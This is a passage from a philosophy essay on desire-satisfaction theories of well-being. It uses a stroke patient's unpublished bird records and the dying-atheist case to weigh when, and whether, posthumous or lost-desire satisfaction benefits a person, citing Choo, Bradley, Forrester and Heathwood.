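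- You gave a speech last night. This morning you can't remember whether you thanked the host, and you want to have done so. In fact you did, out of habit, though you had no desire to at the time. If this is good for you, it seems to be good for you today, because yesterday you didn't care.
- Today you want a journal to accept your paper tomorrow. Tomorrow it does, but a bout of depression has taken away the desire. If the acceptance is good for you, it seems to be good for you tomorrow, because today you don't have it.

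The depression ends your desire for acceptance much as the stroke ended Marta's desire for publication, so the later-time view puts her benefit in Year 5. Lin adds that the person must exist. A benefit begins at the earliest time when the person exists, has had the desire, and what they desired has come about. It ends at the latest time when the person exists and either still has the desire or what they desired is still the case. In version B, Marta dies before the records appear, so the benefit never begins.

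Purves (2017), in *Desire satisfaction, death, and time*, proposes that the benefit occurs at a "fusion" of the two times. A university class that meets on Mondays and Fridays takes place at a time made up of both days, with a gap in between. Similarly, Marta's benefit would occur at a time made up of Years 1 to 3 and the period after publication. On this view, there is no benefit in either Year 2 or Year 5 taken alone. Choo finds this puzzling because part of the class happens on Monday, so part of the benefit should occur in Year 2.

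One can also deny that the benefit has a date. Harry Silverstein thinks it makes no sense to ask when something is good for a person. Bramble goes further and argues that people are well or badly off only over a whole life, not at particular times. He has defended hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter to well-being, but he points out that a desire theorist could add satisfied desires directly to the value of a life. Publication would then make Marta's life better without improving any particular year of it, and satisfying a childhood desire to ride a roller coaster would not have to improve the person's childhood.

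Bramble mentions another option. The value of Marta's life could depend on how highly she would rank it among all her possible lives if she were calm and fully informed. That ranking wouldn't depend on what she wanted in any particular year, so this option avoids the problem of changing desires. She might well rank a life that ended with her records in print above one that ended with them in a drawer.

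The view that people are not better or worse off at particular times conflicts with how they talk. They constantly describe times as good or bad for them, and seem to mean it. Choo notes that researchers claim to measure how well-being changes over time. In Marta's case, it would be odd to deny that the evening in the crowded concert hall was bad for her. Bramble can reply that the fear made her life worse, but he can't say that it made her worse off that night.

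### A view with a misleading name

Sarch defends Weak Concurrentism, which, unlike some other concurrentist views, allows that satisfying a past desire can benefit a person. He rejects Strong Concurrentism, which counts only desires about the present, partly because of a case from Phillip Bricker. In it, a man achieves all the goals of his youth and in old age looks back on them with disgust. Bricker thinks the regret makes the man's life go worse. Strong Concurrentism can't give that result, because the old man's desire is about the past.

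Weak Concurrentism therefore has to count desires about other times. Sarch also accepts that, on his view, wishes a person gave up long ago still count towards their welfare, so he has to defend it against the case of a dying atheist, discussed below. "Concurrent" probably means that the person has the desire while it is true that its object obtains at some time, past, present or future. Marta wants the records published in Year 2, and her desire meets this condition if it is already true then that they will be. Weak Concurrentism counts desires the person lost long ago, so it is a prior-desire view, whatever its exact wording.

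Dorsey also describes "concurrentism lite", which requires a desire and its object to coincide only for benefits that occur at a particular time. Satisfying a desire about the future would still benefit the person, but the benefit would not occur at any particular time. Dorsey objects that a large share of benefits would then have no date, because so many desires are about the future. Marta's records could benefit her on this view too, so it belongs with the prior-desire views.

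### What the records are worth to Marta

To compare the views numerically, suppose that Marta's wish has a strength of 12, the figure in Forcehimes's example, and that a satisfied desire gives a benefit equal to its full strength in each year the benefit lasts. Suppose also that she wanted the records to be available to other people, a state that lasts beyond the day of publication.

On the time-of-desire view, Marta benefits in Years 1, 2 and 3:

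12 × 3 = 36

The total is 36 in version A and 36 in version B, because she had the wish for the same three years in both. On the later-time view, version A benefits her in Years 5 and 6:

12 × 2 = 24

Version B has no value for her. Only the comparisons between the numbers are meaningful, because counting in months instead of years would change 36 and 24 to 432 and 288.

The alternative is to treat 12 as the total and spread it evenly over the period of benefit. Marta then gets 4 a year for three years on the time-of-desire view, or 6 a year for two years on the later-time view.

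| When the benefit occurs | Full payout, version A | Full payout, version B | 12 spread out, version A | 12 spread out, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of desire | 36 (Years 1 to 3) | 36 (Years 1 to 3) | 12 (4 a year) | 12 (4 a year) |
| Later time | 24 (Years 5 and 6) | 0 | 12 (6 a year) | 0 |

In version A, the gap between the two views disappears when the 12 is spread out, so the gap came from how the 12 was distributed. The gap in version B remains because Lin requires the person to exist.

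The views also differ on whether delay reduces the benefit. On the later-time view with full benefits, publishing at the start of Year 6 instead of Year 5 would halve Marta's benefit to 12, and publishing after her death would give her none. On the time-of-desire view, she would get 36 whether the agent published in Year 8 or Year 80, unless she also wanted it published soon.

The other answers are harder to put into figures. On Baber's view, Marta would receive 12 every year after publication for as long as people could read the records, perhaps for centuries after her death. On the fusion and no-date views, no single year can be given a figure, so the simplest option is to add 12 once to the total for her life.

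### Forcehimes's objections

Forcehimes argues that the later-time view gives implausible results with either method of distributing the benefit. In his example, someone wants their country to hold the most all-time Olympic gold medals. They want this from Monday to Wednesday, then get bored, and the country holds the record from Tuesday to Friday. If the desire has a strength of 12 and the benefit is spread over those four days, the person gets 3 a day. If they die at midnight on Wednesday instead of getting bored, the same 12 is spread over only Tuesday and Wednesday, so their death makes those days twice as good, at 6 each, although nothing about the days themselves is different.

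The same thing happens to Marta. In version A, Year 5 is worth 6 to her because she dies at the end of Year 6. If she had lived two years longer, it would have been worth only 3. So how much she gains in Year 5 depends on when she dies, which nobody knows yet. That conflicts with one of Lin's reasons for the later-time view, which is that a person isn't receiving a benefit now if one of its conditions might never be met.

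Spreading the benefit creates a similar problem for the time-of-desire view, though Forcehimes doesn't discuss this. If Marta's stroke had happened a year earlier, Years 1 and 2 would have been worth 6 each instead of 4.

Repeating the full benefit at each interval avoids this problem but creates another. Forcehimes imagines a five-year-old who reads a book about space travel and forms a very weak desire, of strength 1, that humans are not alone in the universe. Suppose aliens do exist and the child keeps the desire until dying at 75. If the benefit accrues daily, it comes to more than 25,000 units, which is a lot for such a weak desire. On the later-time view, the total would be the same even if the child lost the desire the next day and never thought about it again, because the benefit lasts for as long as the person is alive and the aliens exist.

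If Marta had lived for twenty years after publication, her records would have been worth 240 to her on this view, even if she had taken no further interest in them. Forcehimes notes that a time-of-desire view with full payouts avoids this problem because the benefit stops accumulating when the desire ends. Satisfying a lifelong desire can still add up to a large benefit, but that is easier to accept because the person had the desire all that time.

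The later-time view dates Marta's benefit more naturally, but the time-of-desire view gives a more sensible amount. A supporter of the later-time view could stop tying the size of a benefit to the strength of the desire, but Forcehimes thinks this would be unwelcome. There would then be no obvious way to explain why publishing the records should matter more to Marta than confirming that there is life on another planet.

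### The case for posthumous benefit

The argument that events after a person's death can affect their well-being appears, in different forms, in work by George Pitcher, Joel Feinberg, Steven Luper and David Boonin, whom Asker cites as its defenders. They mostly discuss harm. In one of Boonin's examples, a woman wants her ashes scattered at the top of her favourite mountain, and after her death her husband flushes them down the toilet. The matching argument for benefit goes like this:

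1. A person can benefit when something they want comes about, even if they never learn of it.
2. Living people want some things to happen after they die.
3. An event after a person's death can make it true that they get what they wanted.
4. The one who benefits is the living person who had the desire.
5. So an event after a person's death can benefit that person.

Most desire theorists already accept the first premise. Parfit used it to argue that death makes no difference, in a passage that Dorsey quotes. Suppose a man wants to be a successful parent, but he lives in exile and never learns how his children's lives turn out. Parfit asks how it can matter whether the man is dead when his children fail, if their failures are bad for him even though he never hears of them. His death only ensures that he will never know.

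Parfit's case is also relevant to Marta's payments to her grandson. If she wanted to be the grandmother who helped him through his training, and he qualifies in Year 8 because of her money, a wish about her own life has come true. If the first premise is right, it does not seem to matter whether she could have learned of it.

The third premise needs more care because Marta may get what she wanted without the agent having made the difference. Like Boonin and Luper, Asker assumes that an event harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the same is true of benefits, and Marta's daughter would have published the records anyway, the agent's action adds nothing to Marta's well-being, even if the records being published does. The argument can therefore succeed without showing that any particular action by the agent benefited her.

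### Is there anyone left to benefit?

The obvious objection is that Marta no longer exists by Year 8. Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that nothing can harm the dead, because interests need someone to hold them and death removes the holder. If he is right, publication in Year 8 cannot benefit Marta either.

The fourth premise is the standard answer. The person who benefits is Marta as she was when alive, who existed and wanted the records published. Philosophers give a similar answer about the harm of dying. Luper (2009), reviewing Ben Bradley's book *Well-being and Death*, reports general agreement that the person whom death harms is the person who dies.

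Identifying the living Marta as the one who benefits doesn't show that she benefits while alive. If the benefit instead comes in Year 8, as Baber would say, she must have some level of well-being while dead. Bradley thinks the dead have a well-being level of zero. He argues from the case of Kris, who must either be killed at once by a falling anvil or spend ten years in a coma and then die. Kris could reasonably be indifferent between the two, which Bradley thinks makes sense only if both are worth zero to Kris.

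Luper replies that having no level of well-being is different from having a level of zero, just as the number 5 has no temperature rather than a temperature of zero. Nothing good or bad happens to Kris in the ten years after his death, so the sum is zero, but the same is true of a shoe, which has no level of well-being. In Luper's view, someone has a level of well-being only while they have the capacity for something good or bad to happen to them. People keep that capacity while they sleep and lose it when they die.

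Even if Bradley is right, the publication doesn't help Marta in Year 8. Choo points out that if a dead person's well-being stays at zero whatever happens, nothing can raise it.

Luper's test also raises a question about where Lin should set the cut-off. Marta in Year 5 can still enjoy quiet music, so she has a level of well-being. Suppose, though, that the stroke had left her permanently unconscious. On Lin's wording, she would still get 24 from publication because she would still exist, but she would get nothing if publication came a day after her death. If nothing can be good or bad for a permanently unconscious person at the time, the cut-off ought to come at the end of consciousness rather than at death.

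### Can the future improve the past?

Placing the benefit in Years 1 to 3 solves the problem of the missing person, but it seems to require backward causation, since something the agent does in Year 8 would have to change how Marta was doing six years earlier.

Defenders reply that later events can settle how to describe earlier ones without causing anything in the past. Choo reports two of Bruckner's examples. A shooting becomes a killing only if the victim dies of the wound, which may happen later. And if somebody predicts a sea battle tomorrow, whether the prediction is true today seems to depend on what happens tomorrow. Just as the victim's death doesn't change the bullet's path, publication in Year 8 wouldn't change Marta's mood or bank balance in Year 2. It would only make it true that in Year 2 she wanted something that was going to happen, which on Bruckner's view means her desire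 was already satisfied then.

This answers the charge of backward causation, but it leaves open whether a satisfied desire works like a killing. Choo compares satisfying a desire to getting tenure, a permanent university post. An academic whose application will be approved next month doesn't have tenure today, even if the approval is certain. He thinks a desire, likewise, isn't satisfied until you get what you want. On his view, Marta's desire is not yet satisfied in Year 2, when publication is still only a prospect.

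Choo also tries to show that Bruckner's reasoning leads to absurdity. Suppose that in 2025 Eve wants to be pregnant in 2026, and she will be. If her desire is satisfied in 2025 because it is already true that she will become pregnant, then by the same reasoning it was satisfied in 1999, 26 years before she had it, because it was already true that she would want this and get it. Anyone who counts a future event in advance, but not a future desire, needs to explain the difference.

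Dorsey's account suggests an explanation of why the two conditions differ. If a benefit has to appeal to the person when they receive it, Eve must have the desire at that time, but the pregnancy can come later. In 1999 the idea of being pregnant in 2026 means nothing to her. However, somebody who shares Choo's reaction to the tenure case will still think that in 2025 Eve hasn't got what she wants.

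Choo also replies that people usually want the event itself, not the truth of a statement about it. Eve wants to be pregnant; she isn't hoping that a sentence about 2026 is true in 2025. Marta likewise wanted birdwatchers to be able to read her records, and in Year 2 they couldn't.

### Does any time fit?

Choo uses these points to argue more generally against posthumous benefit. If publication in Year 8 benefits Marta, it must do so after her death, before her death, or at no time. After her death, neither she nor her level of well-being exists. Before her death, the publication hasn't happened. A benefit with no date would be strange, since the desire and the publication both have dates.

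People who think that death is bad for the person who dies face a similar puzzle about when it is bad, but they can compare the life that ended with the longer one the person would otherwise have had. Choo argues that defenders of posthumous benefit can't use the same solution. To show that Marta is better off if the records appear in Year 8 than if they don't, they must first show that the records' appearance is good for her, which is the point in dispute.

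How far the argument succeeds depends on which of these drawbacks seems least serious. Choo's case against putting benefits after death is strong because it needs only the fact that Marta no longer exists. His case against putting them before death depends on treating satisfaction like tenure, which Bruckner and Dorsey reject. The objection to undated benefits is strongest against theories on which some benefits have dates and others don't. It is weaker against Bramble, who thinks no benefit has a date, but anyone who agrees with him has to give up the idea that Marta had better and worse years.

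Boonin's whole-life sense of benefit is the most modest way of accepting posthumous benefit. It requires only that Marta's life contains more of what she wanted if her thirty-year project reaches its readers than if it doesn't. A desire theorist can find that plausible while unsure which years of her life, if any, the publication improves.

### The dying atheist

A man has been an atheist all his adult life and has always wanted no priest at his deathbed. When he is dying, he asks for one. If earlier desires count, more of his desires may support turning the priest away than letting him in.

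Suppose he wanted the priest kept away for 40 years, at a strength of 6, and now wants the priest called, at a strength of 12. On a time-of-desire view that gives full credit for each year, keeping the priest away is worth 6 × 40 = 240. Calling the priest is worth 12, even if the deathbed wish gets a whole year's credit. Refusing his dying request therefore seems to be better for him.

Sarch reports Chris Heathwood's objection that counting long-gone desires makes a theory "in some cases, as paternalistic as any objective list theory". An objective list theory treats certain things as good for people whether or not they want them. Krister Bykvist objects that each stage of a person's life deserves to have its autonomy respected. Both objections are hard to dismiss, because many people like the desire theory for leaving a person's good up to them.

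One response is to give less weight to older desires. If each year further back counts 10% less, the atheist's 40 years come to about 59 instead of 240, still more than 12. If each year counts half as much as the one after it, they come to about 12, and a slightly stronger wish in his youth would bring the total above 12 again. Sarch argues that one can construct a similar case for any discount.

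Another response is that the man may want a priest only if he isn't asking out of confusion. If he is confused, refusing him would frustrate no desire. Sarch points out that this won't always work, because the man's request could be unconditional. The distinction between lost and abandoned desires may help more. If the man has reconsidered religion and changed his mind, his atheist wishes are abandoned, and someone who excludes abandoned desires can send for the priest without weighing them against his present request. If an illness has confused him, his earlier wishes are lost, and they still count.

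Sarch thinks a desire theorist should accept that the earlier wishes count in full, and he offers reasons why this seems worse than it is. People experience their present selves far more vividly than they remember their childhood selves, so they naturally care more about their present selves. That explains why people are drawn to honoring the deathbed request, but it doesn't show that satisfying it adds more to the man's life. People may also be reacting to the calm that a priest's visit might bring him, which is good for him on many theories but is separate from the satisfaction of his desire.

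Bricker's example of a disappointed old man gives some support to the view that satisfying a past desire can benefit a person. If the man's regret in old age can make his successful youth count for less, it seems one-sided to deny that a young man's ideals can affect the value of his old age. Choo does treat the two directions differently, but a desire theorist who sees no reason to do so will find it difficult to ignore the desires a person held during 40 years of atheism.

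On these arguments, the man's earlier wishes carry some weight in the value of his life, but it doesn't follow that anyone should turn the priest away. The figure of 240 depends on counting the full strength of his earlier wish again every year. If each wish is counted once, the deathbed request outweighs the earlier one by 12 to 6.

The atheist is also asking for something now, and so is Marta when she shrinks from the crowd outside the concert hall. She makes no such request about her bird records. Publishing them in Year 5 would satisfy her earlier wish without overriding a present one. Someone could therefore consistently send for the priest, cancel the concerts and still let the agent publish the records.

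## Concurrentist views: no benefit without a present desire

A concurrentist would also send for the dying atheist's priest and cancel Marta's concerts, but would deny that publishing her bird records in Year 5 benefits her. On this view, a person benefits only at times when they want something to be the case and it is. Marta's wish ends in Year 3, before the records appear in Year 5 or Year 8.

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, imagines wanting fame today and becoming famous tomorrow, after losing interest in it. He concludes that the desire was never satisfied. On his theory, the benefit depends on how long someone has a thing while still wanting it and how strongly they want it during that time, not on how long they wanted it beforehand.

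Concurrentists compare what a person has at each time with what they want at that time, so they count later desires as well as current ones. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, considers someone who will want pushpin, a simple children's game, for one more day and poetry for the rest of their life. Giving them pushpin permanently would satisfy today's desire, but on a concurrentist view they would be far better off with poetry.

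The definition depends on tense. "My records are in print" is false in Year 2 and, in version A, true in Year 6. But if "My records come into print in Year 5" is ever true, it is already true in Year 2. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, points out that if people desire things of the second, timeless kind, concurrentism gives the same results as the view that people benefit when they have the desire. Marta would then benefit in Years 1 to 3. So a concurrentist has to say that she wanted her records to be in print, and that in Year 2 they weren't.

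### Why the desire has to last

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century philosopher, compared some objects of desire to Dead Sea apples, which turn to dust and ashes in the mouth. Heathwood uses concurrentism to explain such disappointments. On his view, if someone orders a gadget after watching a late-night advertisement but no longer wants it when it arrives, it doesn't benefit them because the desire has gone. If they are pleased to see it and stay pleased, it does benefit them, even though an advertisement produced the desire.

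Bradley (2016), in *Well-Being at a Time*, argues from the idea that what is good for a person can't be something they are indifferent to. People asked about their lives would hardly say things are going well because they are getting what they no longer care about. Similarly, a girl who dreams of being an astronaut doesn't have a wonderful childhood because she later becomes one. Bradley concludes that things go well for someone at a time only if both the desire and its object are present then.

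Concurrentism also needs no special rule to exclude the dead from benefiting, since they no longer have desires. Those who place the benefit at the later of the two times have to add that the person must still exist. Bradley asks why the person must still exist if they don't have to still care. In his example, you want rhinos to exist until one scares away your dog, and after that you don't care. On the later-time view, the survival of rhinos keeps benefiting you until you die.

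Forrester's main argument is about the size of the benefit. The natural rule for a desire theorist, he thinks, is:

benefit at a time = strength of the desire at that time

Marta's wish for publication has a strength of 12 in Year 2 and 0 in Year 5, so publication is worth nothing to her in Year 5. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what makes it valuable to her then, other than her own attitudes.

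This rule doesn't exclude a benefit in Year 2, when the strength was 12. Forrester argues against that possibility by describing a person who gets what they want only at times when they don't want it. For example, someone might want company all winter and solitude all summer, but get solitude in winter and company in summer. Each desire is fulfilled at some time, but the person never seems to benefit. The case is less convincing when applied to Marta. She wanted the records published once the index was finished, so in Year 2 she wasn't going without anything she wanted for Year 2.

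### Must the person know?

Forrester adds that a person benefits only while they are aware that they want something and that what they want is the case. Awareness here means conscious knowledge, so a person can't be aware of something that isn't true.

Forrester begins with Parfit's story about a stranger on a train. You meet someone who is seriously ill and strongly hope they recover. They do, but you never meet again or hear of it. Few people think the recovery makes your life go better. The usual explanation is that your hope was about somebody else's life. Forrester thinks the explanation is that you don't know, because hearing the news would be good for you. In his second case, an author under a repressive regime has a friend smuggle out his manuscript. The friend publishes it to acclaim, but the author never finds out. The author's desire is about his own life, yet Forrester thinks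 he is no better off.

If only self-regarding desires count, Marta's payments to her grandson may not benefit her even in Year 1. On Forrester's theory, which has an awareness requirement, they can benefit her whenever she knows that he has the money, until the stroke ends her wish to help him.

Some desire theorists explain the author's case differently, saying that people who want something usually also want to know whether they have it, so the author has one desire satisfied and another frustrated. Forrester replies with the example of a dog that wants its owner to be home while the owner is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know, but it seems better off only when it finds the owner.

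The dog is also a problem for Forrester's own theory. An animal with no concept of knowledge may not be aware that it desires anything. After her stroke, Marta may enjoy quiet music without reflecting that she wants it. If awareness of one's desires requires reflection, the theory implies that neither the dog nor Marta benefits, which is hard to believe. Forrester clearly thinks the dog does benefit, so he must mean a less demanding kind of awareness.

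The requirement also removes one of the desire theory's attractions, its implication that betrayals a person never discovers can harm them. Choo sets the requirement aside as a departure from the standard theory. A concurrentist can do the same, because the claim about timing doesn't depend on the requirement.

### Gary in Japan and Helen at karaoke

Choo rejects concurrentism but agrees with it about the bird records. On his own view, which he calls "no-future time-of-desire", satisfying a desire about the past or the present benefits a person while they have the desire. A desire about the future brings no benefit if the person no longer has it when what they wanted happens.

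At 21, Gary loves Japanese culture and wants to live in Japan, so he joins a Japanese company in the hope of a posting there. By his late twenties he has lost this desire, but at 30 the company sends him to Japan for two years. He has no objection to going. Choo thinks living in Japan does not in itself make Gary better off, either at 30, when he no longer wants it, or at 21, when he doesn't yet live there.

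Perhaps Gary wanted to live in Japan only if he still wanted to when the time came. Choo replies that the case seems the same if the wish was unconditional, like his own wish to go on caring for his wife in old age whether or not he wants to then. If every desire about the future were conditional in this way, losing a desire would always prevent its satisfaction, and his conclusion would still follow.

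Helen sang karaoke at university for fun and didn't care how well she sang. At 50 she takes up singing seriously, looks at old photographs and wants to have sung well then. She did sing well, though she doesn't know it. Choo thinks this is good for her at 50. A concurrentist can't agree, because Helen's desire and her good singing are decades apart. Bradley considers a view like Choo's and finds it nearly as plausible as concurrentism.

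Choo concedes that not everyone he has asked shares both reactions. Helen's case seems weaker, since it is easy to suspect that finding out is what would be good for her.

The difference between Choo and the concurrentists could matter to a patient who recovers. Suppose a patient loses a wish in Year 4, their agent carries it out in Year 5, and in Year 6 the patient recovers and wants it to have happened. If the wish was for a lasting state, such as having records available to readers, a concurrentist can say that the benefit begins in Year 6. If the wish was for a single event, such as a concert in a friend's memory, only Choo can say that the patient benefits.

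### Two principles applied to Marta

Because reactions to the cases vary, Choo gives a second argument from two principles, each of which he takes from a philosopher who disagrees with him:

- **Synchronic resonance constraint** (from Dorsey): a person does not benefit at a time unless they have the relevant desire at that time.
- **All-conditions-met principle** (from Lin): a person does not receive a benefit at a time unless, by then, all the necessary conditions for receiving it have been met.

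According to a desire theorist, Marta benefits only if she wants publication and it happens. The table shows when she can benefit under each principle.

| Period | Does Marta have the wish? | Are the records out in version A? | Are the records out in version B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Year 4 | No | No | No |
| Years 5 to 7 | No | Yes | No |
| Year 8 onwards | No | Yes | Yes |

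The argument then runs as follows:

1. By the resonance constraint, publication can benefit Marta only in Years 1 to 3.
2. By the all-conditions-met principle, it can't benefit her before Year 5 in version A or Year 8 in version B.
3. So there is no time at which it benefits her.
4. It doesn't benefit her across her whole life or for eternity, because she didn't have the wish all that time.
5. It doesn't benefit her at no time in particular, because the wish and the publication both have dates.
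6. So it doesn't benefit her.

Her death plays no part in these steps, and the conclusion is the same for both versions.

Dorsey rejects the all-conditions-met principle because he thinks it would move the benefit to Year 5, when Marta is indifferent to publication. Choo answers that the principle only rules out a benefit before Year 5 and doesn't imply that there is one afterwards.

Lin rejects the resonance constraint. He points out that Dorsey doesn't require a person to have the desire when the event happens, so a desire theorist needn't require it when the benefit happens either. Choo thinks the two requirements differ. Without the resonance constraint, something could be good for a person at a time when it means nothing to them, and people were drawn to desire theories to avoid that result.

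Step 4 works against the view that publication makes every year of Marta's life better. But it doesn't exclude Boonin's whole-life benefit, which needn't be spread over the years. Only step 5, the objection to undated benefits, could exclude that. The argument is therefore much stronger against a benefit in a particular year than against a better life overall.

### Desires about the future, and distance

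Concurrentism can count desires about the future, which include much of what people care about. A student who wants to qualify as a doctor benefits on the day she qualifies, provided she still wants it then. The view excludes only desires that end before they are fulfilled. Most people would lose little by this, but someone who dies the day before their life's work appears would lose a lot.

Choo replies that the number of desires people have of a given kind doesn't show whether those desires count toward well-being. If everyone took a drug that made them care little about the present, satisfying the few desires they still had about it would be just as good for them. People also want many things only as a means to something else, and desire theorists see no problem in excluding those desires. Bradley once thought that concurrentism leaves too little well-being at particular moments, and that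 this was a serious objection. He is no longer sure, and suggests that there may be less well-being at each moment than people suppose.

Neither reply addresses the importance of the excluded desires. Publication mattered more to Marta than most of the small desires she satisfied on an ordinary day in Year 2. Concurrentists have to accept that a person's largest project can add less to their well-being than a few pleasant lunches, if the person wants the lunches when they happen but no longer has any desire about the project when it succeeds.

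Dorsey, Purves and Choo raise another objection by asking why distance in time should matter if distance in space doesn't. Choo imagines that he is in Singapore and wants his wife, an astronaut on the moon, not to be unfaithful there. Desire theorists agree that if she is, this is bad for him, even though it happens nearly 400,000 kilometres away.

Bradley answers that people ask how well someone is doing at a particular time, but not at a particular place. If we want to know how things are going for Marta in Year 5, it seems reasonable to look at what is happening then. Choo replies that this confuses when a person benefits with whether they can benefit. People accept that the betrayed husband is harmed without asking where the harm occurs. Similarly, being able to ask how well someone is doing at a particular time doesn't show that a desire and its object must both be present at that time.

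Choo's reply seems right, but it doesn't help Marta, because on his own view it is the two principles, not distance, that keep her from benefiting. Bradley raises a harder case. You want the New York Yankees to win baseball's World Series, which they do in October, but you are stranded in Antarctica and don't know what month it is. On plain concurrentism, you benefit if it is October but not if it is September or November, although nothing about you is different. Choo's view has a similar problem, since you would benefit in November but not in September. Forrester can avoid this problem by saying that you never benefit, because you don't know about the win in any of the three months. Bradley takes the case as a sign that enjoyment matters rather than desire.

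### Gary changed his mind, but Marta did not

Gary reconsidered Japan and lost interest, and that change of mind might be why he gets no benefit. If so, his case is no evidence about Marta, who never reconsidered the bird records.

To test this, suppose instead that Gary still loves Japan at 28, when a head injury wipes out the interest, and the company posts him there at 30. Living in Tokyo still seems to do little for him, since it is now just another city to him. But it is less clear that nothing has gone right for him. His friends might say with some feeling that he got to Japan in the end, which would be odd if he had simply changed his mind about it.

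In another version of Forrester's story, the author loses the desire before publication, either because he has moved on to other projects or because the regime has brainwashed him. He then learns that the book is out and feels indifferent. Forrester thinks publication doesn't benefit him in either case. Many readers will agree about the author who moved on but hesitate over the one who was brainwashed. They might hesitate only because the regime wronged him and publication defeats the regime's purpose, which could matter without benefiting him.

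So the cases against abandoned desires give only weak evidence about lost ones. The two principles apply equally to both, because they depend on whether the desire is present, not on how it ended. Whether that is a strength or an oversight depends on why resonance matters. Choo quotes Peter Railton, who thought a person's good must be something they would find compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". Gary at 30 is rational and aware, and Japan doesn't attract him. Marta in Year 5 is neither in the relevant sense. If she were both, she might well want the records published, since she never decided against it.

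Choo suggests that his arguments also apply to theories that count the desires people would have if they were rational and informed. This holds for Gary, whom one can imagine as fully rational at every age, but it doesn't obviously hold for Marta. On such a theory, publication in Year 5 could resonate with her in the required way. Publication in Year 8 could not, because she no longer exists by then. This would be a reason to think that she benefits only in version A.

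By the same reasoning, a rational and informed Marta might want to be a concertgoer, but that would hardly make sitting in a crowded hall good for the real Marta, who is frightened there. Heathwood rejects these theories partly because giving someone what they would ideally want, when they don't actually want it, needn't be good for them. A defender could reply that the ideal Marta would take the real Marta's fear into account. That would protect her from the concerts and preserve the case for the records, but it makes what is good for her depend on what someone unlike her would choose.

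### What concurrentism still counts

On a concurrentist view, Marta's desires after the stroke, for quiet music and for an escape from crowds, count in full, and her older wishes don't count against them. The agent benefits her by playing the music and harms her by sending the car. Her older wishes are still useful as evidence because, as Heathwood notes, past desires are often good indicators of present ones. Someone who didn't know what to play for her in Year 4 could start with the composers she used to book.

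In Years 1 to 3 she benefits from more than concerts. If she wants the index to be making progress, and it is, she has what she wants while she wants it. She may also want a reliable arrangement that keeps her records safe whatever happens to her. This desire is about the present, because the arrangement can already exist in Year 2, much as a house can be insured even if it never burns down.

If she wants the arrangement with a strength of 4, it is worth 4 × 3 = 12 to her over the three years. That figure is the same in version A, version B and a version where the company running the agent unexpectedly collapses in Year 4 and the records never appear, so the agent's later success adds nothing to it. But a plan that could never have worked, because the agent had no permission to publish, would not have satisfied her desire even in Year 2.

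However, desire theorists generally count only what people want for its own sake. If Marta wants the arrangement only so that the records will appear, it doesn't benefit her directly. It does so only if she also values having her affairs in order, or being someone who doesn't leave her work to chance. Many people do seem to value this, but probably less than they value the work.

Suppose the agent tells her in Year 2 that everything is in place, and it isn't. She may feel just as calm as if it were true, but on plain concurrentism her desire for a reliable arrangement is still frustrated. Forrester agrees that she gains nothing, because nobody can know something false. He would also deny her the benefit if the plan was sound but she believed in it only because of an advertisement, since a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge.

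Heathwood's preferred theory gives the opposite answer. He thinks well-being consists in wanting something and believing one has it, whether or not the belief is true. He says it is good for a person to think that others will follow their wishes for their corpse.

| Marta's situation in Year 2 | Plain concurrentism | Forrester | Heathwood's preferred theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is reliable and she knows it | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit |
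| The plan is reliable but she has no idea whether it is | Benefit | None | None |
| The plan is reliable and she believes an advertisement that says so | Benefit | None | Benefit |
| The plan is unreliable and she believes it is reliable | None | None | Benefit |

On Heathwood's theory, Marta's belief in Year 2 that the records will appear also benefits her directly, whatever the agent later does. A company could then give its customers the whole benefit of a continuing agent by convincing them that they had one. Heathwood thinks people who object to such deceptions notice that a deceived life lacks something else, such as dignity or achievement. Forrester objects that the theory would make it rational for people to deceive themselves whenever that is easier than getting what they want. People drawn to the desire theory because it concerns how things really are have a good reason, shown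 in the last row of the table, to prefer one of the other two columns.

### When a desire fades

Dementia may weaken a wish over years, whereas a stroke can end it in a day. Suppose Marta has dementia instead of a stroke, and that by the end of her first year of illness she has wanted publication for ten years at a strength of 12. In the following years the strength falls to 8, then 4, then 0.

If benefit is measured by the strength of the desire when it is satisfied, and publication counts only once, it is worth 12, 8, 4 or 0, depending on the year in which the agent publishes. If Marta instead wants the records to remain available, and each year of availability counts, publishing at the start of the first year of illness is worth 12 + 8 + 4 = 24. Waiting one year cuts that to 12, and waiting two cuts it to 4. An agent designed only to maximize this benefit would hurry, and might publish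 a rougher index than Marta wanted.

Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, argues that tying benefit to a desire's strength at one moment gives the wrong results. A driver's furious wish to shout at another motorist may be stronger, for a minute, than a writer's long-held wish to finish a book. Shouting would then benefit the driver more than finishing the book benefits the writer. If the writer's enthusiasm dips just before the last page, finishing would also benefit the writer much less. Similarly, publishing could benefit Marta more on a good morning than on a bad afternoon.

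A concurrentist could distinguish how strong a desire feels from how strong it is, since a dormant desire can still be strong. Marta might stop talking about the records while still wanting them published almost as much as before. Mariqueo-Russell accepts the distinction but thinks it only reduces the problem, because a desire's actual strength also goes up and down.

Heathwood suggests treating a desire that changes while it is being satisfied as a series of brief desires, each with its own strength. Mariqueo-Russell objects that this favours activities over achievements. If each desire lasts a second, a 90-minute football match satisfies 5,400 of them, while reaching the summit of Everest satisfies one. A concert in Year 2 would outweigh the moment of publication by a similar margin, unless Marta wanted the records to stay in print.

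Mariqueo-Russell proposes basing the benefit of fulfilling a desire on the desire's average strength over its lifetime, and increasing that benefit the longer the person has held it. Each further year would add less than the one before, so that weak but very old desires don't outweigh everything else. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood reports wide agreement that stronger desires count for more, but less agreement on whether duration matters.

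The table applies both rules to Marta, taking the average up to the year of publication.

| Year of illness | Strength that year | Value by strength that year, counted once | Average strength so far | Years held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Second | 8 | 8 | 11.6 | 11 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 11, but she has lost the wish | 12 |

Under the averaging rule, the decline hardly matters as long as some of the wish remains, and the extra years may even make up for the lower average. A single bad afternoon has almost no effect. The rule seems closer to what people would say about a project someone has cared about for a decade.

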